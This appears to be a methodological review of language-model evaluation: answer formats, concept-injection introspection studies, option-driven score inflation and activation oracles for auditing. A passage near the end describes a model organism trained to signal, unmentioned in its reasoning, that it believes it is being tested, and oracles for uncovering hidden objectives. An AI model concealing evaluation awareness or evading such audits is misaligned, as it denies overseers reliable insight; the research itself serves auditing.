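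Which format scored higher depended on the task and was largely the same across models. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the models averaged 64% with letters and 40% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues, they averaged 34% with letters, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 71% with cloze scoring. Language models learn to continue passages in their basic training, whereas questions such as "Which of these is a renewable energy source?" make little sense without the list of answers. Giving the models up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps but often did not remove them.

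Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the better format for each question, using human judgements about which questions read like sentences to complete and which needed a comparison of options. This usually gave lower accuracy than using the better format for the whole benchmark. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 17 points lower on average. A classifier trained on which format had worked for the model raised accuracy by about 6 points on HellaSwag and 7 on two other continuation tasks. They conclude that people can't easily see which format works better for a model.

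A simpler explanation for much of this gain is that the classifier could use the position of the correct answer, which, according to the paper, it receives along with the question and the options. Suppose a model always picks A from two lettered options and is right 53% of the time with cloze scoring. A classifier that chose letter scoring whenever the answer was A, and cloze scoring whenever it was B, would raise accuracy to about 76% without revealing any knowledge. The largest reported gain was on a two-option task, where Qwen3-0.6B went from 53% to 81%. The human judgements depended on the wording of the questions and not on the position of the answer, so a classifier trained on them could not learn this shortcut.

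## Does a yes about an injected thought report anything?

The usual concept-injection prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 said yes and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When injected with a vector for text in capital letters, for example, it reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the publicly released Claude models never said yes. Their actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, far below 20%.

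### Why the yes matters

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective:

- The description of the internal state is accurate.
- It depends causally on that state, so a different state would lead to a different description.
- The influence stays inside the model, which must not work out its state by reading what it has already written.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

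Naming the injected concept does little to meet the fourth condition, because the vector makes the model more likely to say that word anyway. If a researcher stimulated neurons that make a model write "love" and asked what it was thinking about, the model could truthfully answer "love" without having recognised anything about itself.

Injecting the concept "bread" pushes a model towards the word "bread", not towards the word "yes". A model that says yes only after an injection therefore seems to need a further step to get from the concept to the fact that something unusual is present. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence for the fourth condition but does not claim that the condition has been met.

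The "bread" vector could also produce a "yes" more simply, by making the model more likely to talk about bread, which it can do by claiming to detect a thought. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could still talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Leaving out the explanation of the set-up made more difference. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

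Even when a test requires both a yes and the name of the injected concept, each could have its own explanation that doesn't require the model to detect the injection. Suppose an injected "bread" vector makes yes more likely on any question. The model would say yes first because the prompt asks that question first, and the vector would then push it to write "bread". This reply would satisfy all of Lindsey's grading rules, including the rule that detection must come before the name. The trials with no injection can't rule this out, because they don't show how an injection affects answers to unrelated questions.

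### A shift towards yes on every question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this problem in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Claude. They put a sentence such as "The door opens slowly" in the prompt, injected a concept while the model processed that sentence, and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured the difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO".

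Without an injection, the average margin was −3.96, which gives yes about 2% of the combined probability of yes and no. The strongest injection in the first layer raised the margin by 3.19, which brought yes to about 32%, so the model would still usually have answered no. But when the researchers measured each margin from the baseline instead of from zero, detection accuracy was 97.3%, where chance is 50%.

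The same injections raised the margin by 3.22 on control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the control questions and the questions about injected thoughts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.01 logits. The small difference is better evidence that the shifts match, since the correlation would be just as high if the control questions had always shifted half as far. In this model, a yes about an injected thought carried no more information about the injection than a yes to a control question.

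Using probabilities instead of replies doesn't avoid this problem. The margin on the detection question separated injected trials from ordinary ones very well, but the margin on the breathing question would also do so. A researcher could use either margin to detect injections from outside, but neither would show that the model had noticed anything.

Lindsey had anticipated the problem, so he injected concepts into Claude while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. Lederman and Mahowald ran the same check on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 20 questions and 750 injected trials for each. For nearly all the questions that a model had answered with no before any injection, the rate of yes answers stayed below 3%. The exceptions were asking Qwen whether it has a special interest in fruits (22.7%) and asking Llama whether snakes have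 eyelids (11.2%).

Counting replies can miss a uniform shift, though. Suppose an injection adds 4 to the margin on every question. A detection question with a margin of −3 moves to +1, and the model says yes 73% of the time. A control question about breathing underwater might move from −10 to −6, where the model says yes only about 0.2% of the time. The model would still almost always answer no to the control question, even though both margins shifted equally. Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing logits. Lederman and Mahowald also looked inside the model with the logit lens. Injections mostly lowered the ratio of yes to no on the control questions but raised it in the middle layers on the detection question, so a uniform shift doesn't explain their results.

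An experiment on Gemma3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports the same conclusion. If a vector worked by pushing the model towards yes, the opposite vector should push it towards no. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model often detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. The model detected the injection in both directions for 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that it seldom detected.

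A single direction, running from the average undetected concept to the average detected one, explained part of the effect. Giving detected concepts the position of undetected ones along that direction lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except that component instead lowered it to 44.4%, so the rest of the vector mattered nearly as much.

Llama-3.1-8B may have behaved differently because of its size, but the studies also injected thoughts at different depths. Hahami and colleagues saw the large shift towards yes when they injected in the first layer. By the middle of the model, the shift was slightly towards no and detection was at chance. Lindsey's best layer was about two thirds of the way through Claude.

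### Finding the injected sentence

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a task in which a shift towards yes couldn't help. They showed it ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked for its number. Each sentence took a turn as the injected one, so a model that favoured the first or last number would score only 10%. Llama scored 88% with an injection in layer 2 and 65% in layer 4, but fell to chance beyond layer 8. Although the 88% is the best of 77 combinations of layer and injection strength, a model guessing 500 times per combination would hardly ever exceed 15% on any of them.

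In a second task, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel any preference for one position. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths of 3 and 7 in layer 3. It was lower when the strengths were closer together, which suggests the model's answer depended on the size of the disturbance.

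The same model whose yes/no answers carried no specific signal could thus identify where an injection was and how strong it was. This is good evidence that the information was available to the model when it answered, but weaker evidence that the model recognised an injection as such. Later parts of the model may simply attend more to the disturbed sentence, which would make its number a likely answer to any "Which sentence...?" question. The equivalent of the breathing question would be to keep the injection and ask which sentence mentions an animal. If the model tended to pick the injected sentence there too, its success on the original task would be much weaker evidence that it had recognised the injection.

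In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report the yes/no confound again, with the same correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of 0.006 logits. This is hardly an independent replication, because all three co-wrote the earlier paper with two others and used the same model and the same number of settings. The result led them to drop the yes/no question. They tested six models from the Llama and Gemma families on the two comparison tasks, and all except the smallest, Llama-1B, scored well above chance at their best settings.

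They then trained the Llama models to find the injected sentence. Llama-1B's accuracy, averaged over layers and strengths, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. On the strength comparison, which was not in the training, the best average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. A model that always picked the first sentence would score about 50%, the same as chance, so this average is weak support for the paper's claim that the training generalised to a new task. The best single setting, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, is stronger support. Training in one format carried over to the other at some layers and strengths, but not overall.

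Lindsey ran a further test whose result is harder to explain as a general shift. He asked Claude for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually called it an accident, but it more often said that it had meant the word when he added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the answer. A vector for another concept had a smaller effect, and injecting "bread" only during the follow-up question did not produce a similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on whether the earlier activations matched the word.

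### A bias tied to the prompt

Questions about snakes and diamonds test for a general yes-bias, but they are very different from the prompt in an injection experiment, where the model reads that a researcher can alter its activations and will do so on half of the trials. Lederman and Mahowald suspected that an injection might make models agree with any claim in this setting, so they changed the claim while keeping the rest of the prompt's wording.

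In one version, the prompt said the researcher could give the model the sensation of having hands. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. Another version asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies, but always said no when nothing was injected. A model that never says yes without an injection can therefore still have this kind of bias.

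In the layers where Lederman and Mahowald ran these tests, Qwen reported injected thoughts about 30% to 60% of the time, more often than it made any of the false claims. They conclude that some detection remains after accounting for the bias, but how much is hard to judge. Subtracting 29% from the detection rate assumes that Qwen is as likely to falsely claim to detect a thought as to falsely claim to feel hands. Detecting a thought is the more plausible claim for a language model, so the true bias on the detection question could be larger than 29%.

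In another test, the model read a transcript in which a researcher asks a different AI the same question, and then had to say whether that AI had received an injected thought. The model had no evidence about the other AI, and the injection was in the model's own activations. At many injection layers, it said yes about the other AI as often as about itself. At some early layers, it said yes much more often about itself, and an earlier version of the paper cited this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states.

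Lederman and Mahowald later withdrew that reading after further tests showed that most of the gap came from the length of the prompt. The transcript had made the question about the other AI much longer. When they wrote an equally long question about the model itself, the rate of yes in the early layers dropped to about the same low level. A short question about another AI raised the rate, though often not to the level of the short question about the model itself.

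A yes to a question about another AI is also harder to interpret than a yes to a question about a cow. If an injection produces a real signal that something is wrong, but the signal doesn't indicate whose activations are affected, the model could attribute it to whichever system the prompt mentions. A yes to the third-person question could therefore come from either this misattribution or a readiness to agree.

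### Detecting an injection without knowing the concept

When the models said yes, they often named the wrong concept. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 different concepts, so this answer had little to do with which concept was injected. "Apple" seems to be a default for Qwen at least, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Qwen's other wrong answers were also more concrete and more pleasant on average than the injected concepts.

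A stock answer of "apple" doesn't show whether the model has any information about the right word, and neither does an activation oracle's "secret" or "password".

Three further experiments separate the yes from the name:

- The researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread." This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. The largest gain in naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and the largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. With nothing injected, the models still never claimed a detection.
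- In Qwen, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it through the reply. Detection barely changed, but mentions of the right concept fell steeply for injections in the middle and late layers.
- They counted the words before Qwen named a concept. Wrong names came after about 12 words. Right names took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 at layer 35.

Together these results suggest that the model first detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. If the injection continues for long enough, it can push the guess towards the right word. This supports Lindsey's suspicion that a correct name may come from the vector directly influencing the model's output. It also weakens his use of the name to confirm the yes, because a model can correctly report an injection but name the wrong concept, or name the right concept for reasons unrelated to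 detection.

Macar and colleagues similarly found that in Gemma3-27B, naming an injected thought relies mostly on later layers than detecting one does. They also found that detection survives several changes to the prompt. When the prompt told the model to be conservative because only 20% of trials had an injection, its false-positive rate stayed at zero and it still detected injections at a moderate rate. False positives rose and detections fell when the prompt asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, or when it hinted that an injected thought would feel like something "on the tip of your tongue". Detection was also unreliable when the model had to write the answer as a character in a story.

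### Injected thoughts and suggestive prompts

Even after all these controls, a yes may report only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Lindsey's trials come in two kinds, with and without an injection. "My activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so accuracy can't show which of the two a yes expresses.

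They set two conditions for calling a report introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that nobody could work out the answer from the input text. Concept injection meets this condition by design. The second is that the report comes from a representation about another internal state. Depending on an internal state is not enough, since a model's classification of a film review also depends on its activations. Reliability is not enough either, since a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector was unusually long could detect injections well without monitoring anything in the sense they intend.

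To test whether the models were detecting injections or just anything unusual, the experiment included trials with a suggestive prompt and nothing added to the activations. One such prompt told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi. Given two options, "injected" and "not injected", Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9% of injected trials, none of the ordinary trials, and 48.5% of the trials with a suggestive prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections more often, but they also labelled many suggestive prompts as injections.

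The two-option format makes this look worse than it is. A model that has just received orders to obsess about sushi must choose between an injected thought and no injected thought, and neither fits well. The fairer test adds a third option, a manipulated prompt. Here are the answers of Llama-3.1-70B under one of the two wordings that Singh and colleagues tried:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
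|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Wrote a suggestive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

They count this as a failure because the model described real injections as injections and as manipulated prompts about equally often. But it answered "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after a suggestive prompt. Much of that difference arises because the model reported interference of either kind more often after an injection. When it reported interference, it called it an injection 52% of the time after a real one and 38% of the time after a suggestive prompt, which is weak evidence that it could tell the two apart. With the other wording, the same model was near chance and favoured the injection option throughout, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

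The depth of the injection may also have made the task harder. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best results came from injecting at layer 2, close to the start of the model. Altering activations there may affect later layers in much the same way as altering the text. A model that can't tell the two apart at layer 2 could still do so when the injection is two thirds of the way through.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, dispute the idea that models detect oddness in general. They showed three models ten labelled words, injected a concept into one of the words or into none, and asked for the label or "none". They took as the answer whichever allowed option had the highest logit for the first token of the reply. This method needed no LLM judge, and the models had not yet written any text that could reveal the answer. The models named the right position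 in 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six sets of labels.

When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, the models named the right position in 0% to 7% of trials and reported an injection about as often as they did when there was none. This rules out the explanation that the models report any large disturbance. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference between concepts and random vectors, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts, out of thousands, that the models located best, and did not select the random vectors this way. Lindsey found that Claude noticed random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only at four times the strength that worked for concepts.

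The two results are compatible if the models respond to concepts that don't fit the context. They would then respond to "sushi" whether it came from a vector or a strange instruction, but not to noise. Zou and colleagues also tested text by putting the concept's word in the list without an injection, and the models rarely picked it out. But one more unrelated word in a list of ten is not out of place, so it is much less odd than an order to obsess about sushi.

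Their study also gives some support to Lindsey's claim that a yes needs an extra step. An attention head is a unit that brings in information from other positions in the text. The researchers identified 32 heads in each model that influence whether it reports an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer that influence which position it names. They then made the first group behave as if the injection were at one position and the second group as if it were at another. The models named the second group's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3% to 5%. When the first group behaved as if there had been no injection, the models mostly answered "none", even though the second group still carried the location. The models therefore do not translate the injection directly into an answer.

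Zou and colleagues count this as introspection under Lindsey's conditions and see detecting an anomaly as a possible first stage of it. Singh and colleagues would require more, since even a simple alarm has a step that determines whether it goes off. They disagree more about what should count as introspection than about what the models did.

### Controls for each format

Changing the labels in the ten-position task affected the results as much as changing the model did. Llama-3.1-8B named the right position 72% of the time when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, and 27% when they were the words "one" to "ten" in random order. With nothing injected, it correctly answered "none" for 29 of 30 lists when the labels were letters in order, but for only 4 of 30 when they were shuffled digits. A researcher who tried only one set of labels could have found false positives on almost none of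 the lists or on most of them, depending on the set.

Another format requires checking whether the text alone predicts the correct answer. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input could predict some of these labels as well as the model did. When they instead based the labels on a direction in activation space that did not match the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

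| Format | What could produce a right answer without detection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | An injection makes yes more likely on every question | Same injection with unrelated questions, comparing logits |
| Yes/no | An injection makes the model agree with claims in this kind of prompt | Same wording and length with a false claim, such as having hands |
| Naming the concept | The vector pushes the model towards the word | Stop the injection before the reply and score naming separately from detection |
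| Naming the concept | A stock answer such as "apple" happens to fit | Grade the same replies against other concepts |
| Finding the injected sentence | The model prefers a position, or any disturbed text | Rotate the injection, allow "none", and ask an unrelated question about the sentences |
| Comparing strengths | The model prefers one position | Swap the strengths |
| Injection, prompt or nothing | The model prefers one option | Shuffle the options and compare answers across all three kinds of trial |
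| Predicting labels based on activations | The labels follow from the text | A classifier that sees only the text |

None of these controls can establish the second of Singh and colleagues' conditions, that the report comes from a representation about the model's own state. They suggest testing this by separating the state from the cue that triggers the report. If a model seems to detect injections by the length of its activations, a researcher could lengthen them without injecting anything, or inject a concept while keeping the length normal, and see whether the answers track the length or the injection. They would also check whether the signal has other effects, such as making the model more cautious about its other answers after an injection, when nobody has asked about injected thoughts.

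## When options raise the score, where does the extra come from?

Models usually score higher when a question includes options, and the extra right answers can come from four sources. The model may guess. The options may contain clues that give the answer away. The model may work out the answer from the question and its own knowledge, without using the text, recording or activations the question is about. Or it may recognise an answer it couldn't produce, as a person may recognise a forgotten name on hearing it. The last case is the only one in which the model had knowledge that the open-ended question didn't reveal.

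### Guessing

The estimate for yes/no questions extends to any number of options. If a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses among *k* options on the rest, its score will be

$$\text{observed} = p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

With *p* = 0.30, the model scores 47.5% on four-option questions and 65% on two-option questions, although it knows the same 30% in both cases. Solving for *p* gives the usual correction for guessing:

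$$p = \frac{k \times \text{observed} - 1}{k - 1}$$

The correction removes only random guessing. If the same model can rule out two of the four options on every question it can't answer, it will score 65%, or 53% after the correction. The 23 points above the 30% it can answer come from ruling out options, which the model may do through real partial knowledge or only because some options sound silly.

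### Clues in the options

The simplest test for clues in the options is to hide the question and see whether a model can still pick the right answer. By 2024 researchers had shown that several open models beat chance this way. In the original TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model could score high just by picking the odd one out of four options, so a new version has only two.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. The last column shows their results corrected for guessing.

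| Test | Options | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, new version | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |

The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and did even better on GoldenSwag, a subset chosen to reduce this problem. MMLU-Pro's makers had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong answers for MMLU questions to bring the number of options to ten. This made random guessing less useful but apparently added clues, since the corrected score rose from 19% to 34%. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited twelve multiple-choice tests and found that the added options included implausible ones and sometimes a second correct answer.

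Chandak and colleagues measured how many clues a model could learn to use, which may be more than it uses in an ordinary test. Without training to use these clues, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on the MMLU-Pro options, or 14% after the correction.

Stronger models need no such training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options, without the questions, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the written reasoning relied on shallow clues. For a question about which object could demonstrate an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer.

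In other cases the model guessed the missing question and then answered it. When this led to the right option on ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it led to a wrong option. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, and their written reasoning may not show how they chose. Still, these match rates suggest that models often use knowledge of the subject when they succeed without the question. *BenchMarker* therefore counts an item as flawed only if models pick the right option without seeing the question and also guess the question wrong.

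That distinction makes sense for a science exam, where the examiner wants to measure knowledge of science. It doesn't help an auditor using an activation oracle. If the oracle can infer the likely answer from the list of options, its answer is not evidence about the activations, however good the inference is.

### Letters and positions

A model may also prefer an option because of its letter or its place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that *letter bias* could arise because "A" is more common in English text than "D", and *position bias* because the model read the last option most recently. *SCOPE* (2025) found that, among older models, the ChatGPT and Llama models picked the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last.

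*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in newer models by putting the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, then C, then D. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
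| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The five examples made the smallest model far worse, so part of the bias came from the prompt. The effect was often larger in other languages. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the difference was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost none of the effect in these tests.

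A preference for one letter doesn't raise the overall score if the right answers are spread evenly, because the model gains on some questions and loses on others. In the study of pedagogical knowledge, the average over the four placements was very close to the ordinary score. The preference raises the score only when the answer key favours the same letter, which can happen when language models write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested put the right answer at D too rarely when writing questions, and that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and picks B on all other questions. If B is right on 40% of those, the model will score 58%, compared with 47.5% if the right answers were spread evenly, and the correction for guessing won't remove the difference.

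### The same questions with and without options

The best way to measure what options add is to ask every question in both formats. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, using 150 questions about one day's BBC reports in six languages. Six chatbots with web search answered each question once with five options and once without options, except Gemini 3 Pro, which answered only 100 of the questions. This produced 850 pairs of answers. Three LLM judges graded the answers given without options and agreed on 805 of them.

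Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without. The gap was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Guessing alone would make the gap larger for weaker models, since they have more questions to guess on. With five options, a model that can answer half the questions without seeing the options would gain 10 points from guessing, and one that can answer 85% would gain 3.

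For the six chatbots together, random guessing would raise 70.7% to 76.5%, which leaves about 10 of the 16 points to explain. Recognition may not be needed for these either. In a separate test, Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, and chatbots still picked the right option 51% to 61% of the time, although the events had happened after their training. They must have relied mostly on which option sounded plausible. If they did equally well, say 56%, on the questions that they couldn't answer freely, the overall score would be

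$$70.7\% + 29.3\% \times 0.56 \approx 87\%$$

This is almost exactly the observed score. The estimate is rough, because a question that a chatbot with web search can't answer may also be harder to guess than most. But guessing and plausibility could account for the whole gap, and the study offers no evidence that the options revealed hidden knowledge.

The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. That may not hold in larger comparisons, because Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when free answers replaced multiple choice. They also tested one small Qwen model on hard mathematics problems in both formats. In 85% of the cases where its multiple-choice and free-answer results differed, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer.

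*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,080 questions, both with four options and open-ended, about recordings of ten minutes to over two hours. LLM judges scored the open answers from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. The table covers five commercial models and counts an open answer as right if it scored at least 0.8 and as wrong if it scored at most 0.2. In the other 39% of answer pairs, the open answer scored between those cutoffs.

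| | Open answer right | Open answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right option | 21% | 19% |
| Picked a wrong option | 6% | 15% |

The models got three times as many pairs right only in multiple choice as only in open form. They gave a wrong open answer in 34% of pairs, and in more than half of those (19% of all pairs) they picked the right option. Random guessing would account for 8.5 of those 19 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the questions and options without the recordings, and it scored 40.9%, even though they had discarded questions that another model could answer that way. Three of the open-source models scored lower than that with the recordings. At GPT-5.4's rate, guessing, clues and general knowledge would account for about 14 of the 19 points, leaving roughly 5 that could be recognition.

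One example from Huang and colleagues looks like real recognition. The question asked when the first customer in a ten-minute recording begins to speak, and the options were 6:42, 8:12, 8:24 and 9:10. All five models picked 8:12, the right time. Without options, they gave times from 1:14 to 8:44, none within the five seconds that the graders allowed. The models can't simply have picked the option nearest to their own estimate, because for all five that option wasn't 8:12. They may have compared each listed time with the audio at that point. But the five models could also share a bias toward the same option, and Huang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the gap.

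On questions about when something happens, the open-ended score was only 53% of the multiple-choice score, but on counting questions it was barely lower. Random guessing should raise multiple-choice scores on both types, so the options seem to have helped with timing questions in some way beyond guessing. Options can also mislead. On one item, all five models gave the right summary in their own words, but four of them then picked a more dramatic wrong option.

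### What the answerer already knows

GPT-5.4 could answer many questions about recordings it had never heard, and an activation oracle may likewise reason from the question and the options to the likeliest answer. Researchers can find out how much of a score comes from this by giving the answerer less information:

| What the answerer receives | What can produce a right answer |
|---|---|
| Options | Guessing and clues in the options |
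| Question and options | All of the above, plus the answerer's own knowledge |
| Question, options and the text that the target model read | All of the above, plus whatever follows from the text |
| Question, options and activations | All of the above, plus whatever the target model added |

The second row is the *no-activation baseline* and the third is the *text-only baseline*. If an oracle scores 70% with activations and 45% without them, it got useful information from the activations. But if a model that sees only the text also scores 70%, that information may already have been in the text, which the auditor could have read herself.

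*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* applied the text-only baseline to earlier tools of this kind, using six sets of factual questions from previous work, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained on the LatentQA questions to read activations averaged 64%, the same as an untrained copy that saw only the text. With a Ministral model, the activation reader scored 61% and the text-only copy scored 68%.

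The researchers then tested text inversion directly. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for the activation reader, and 76% of athletes' sports, compared with 84%. On these questions, an activation reader could therefore reach nearly the same accuracy by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

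The researchers created PersonaQA, the test with invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later used in a shuffled form, to find out whose knowledge the answers reflected. In the first version, people's attributes fitted the background their names suggested. The second version shuffled the attributes, and the third used made-up countries, foods and sports. After the target model had learned the facts, the activation reader named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. With the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned, so it was apparently guessing a person's country from the name.

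In a final experiment, the reader learned the made-up facts but the target model did not. A faithful reader should have scored close to zero, but this one correctly named up to 45% of the favourite foods. That score can't have come from the target model's knowledge. Guessing explains part of it, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

These questions were open-ended, so an answerer can rely on its own knowledge even without options. Listing options makes this easier, because the answerer only has to rank a few candidates by plausibility. But guessing from names can't explain every tool's results, because the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a wider range of tasks beat untrained copies on the shuffled attributes.

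### Asking in both orders

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, guarded against several of these problems. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, but not to mention this in its written reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt, then gave an oracle activations from before the sign appeared and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

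Because the question never changed, the oracle couldn't tell the prompts apart by reasoning from its wording. It could still have favoured whichever option came first, so the researchers also asked the question with the options swapped. For each order they subtracted the logit for "deployment" from the logit for "evaluation". If the true margin is *m* and the oracle adds *b* to the first option, the average of the two results is

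$$\frac{(m + b) + (m - b)}{2} = m$$

With *m* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, the margins are 2.5 and −1.5, so the oracle gives opposite replies about the same activation. The margins average 0.5, which favours "evaluation". Averaging matters most for the replies and the threshold, since a constant *b* across prompts doesn't affect the AUC.

The researchers tried 18 combinations of three activation depths, two instruction phrasings and three scores (one for each order of the options, plus their average). The best combination named deployment first and had a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. When they switched off the oracle's special training and asked the same question with the same activations, the AUC was 0.362.

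The researchers measured this gain of 0.27 on whichever of the 18 combinations suited the oracle best. When they also picked the best combination for the model without oracle training, its AUC was 0.580 and the gain shrank to 0.05. Reversing the ranking that gave that model an AUC of 0.362 would raise the AUC to 0.638, slightly better than the oracle's. The training may therefore have taught the oracle which answer went with which activations without helping it to separate the two kinds of prompt. That would still help an auditor with no labelled cases, since she couldn't know that the ranking needed reversing.

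The text predicted the section sign better than the oracle did on at least one of the four sets. Prompts from BIG-Bench Hard began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.716 for the oracle.

### Gains that pass these checks

The forced-choice experiment with twenty secret words is the clearest case of recognition by an oracle, because only the activations differed between target models. It is less clear that recognition explains the other gains from options. The oracle may have solved the car-wash problem itself, and its lead over a text-only model on the backtracking questions was too small to rule out luck. Recognition probably explains some of the gain on the audio questions, especially those about times, but the 5-point estimate depends on how closely GPT-5.4's score matches what the other models could score by guessing.

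An auditor who has several models with different known secrets can copy the secret-word design. She can keep the question, options and input text fixed and check whether the oracle's choice changes with the model. If she has only one suspect model and doesn't know its objective, she can at least give the oracle the same question and options with activations from an unmodified version of the model. If the oracle picks the same option for both models, its choice is not evidence of a hidden objective.

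## Whether confidence can be trusted in each format

Even an oracle that really reads activations is often wrong, so an auditor wants a confidence score with each answer. A calibrated score tells her the chance that the answer is right. A score that sorts well is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so she can start with the highest-scoring answers. AUC measures how well a score sorts. A score can be calibrated without sorting well, or sort well without being calibrated.

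Suppose an oracle is right 22% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 22%. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUC is 0.5 because identical scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it instead gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUC would be 1.0 and its calibration error about 0.76.

Torrielli and colleagues found something close to the first case when they asked a real oracle, built on Gemma-2-9B, how confident it was. It wrote "100" on essentially every sample, but only 22% of its answers were right, for a calibration error of 0.78. A standard correction, fitted on half of the samples, cut the error on the other half to 0.013. Because the score was essentially constant, the correction could only replace 100 with roughly the oracle's average accuracy, so the AUC stayed at 0.5.

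### From base models to chat models

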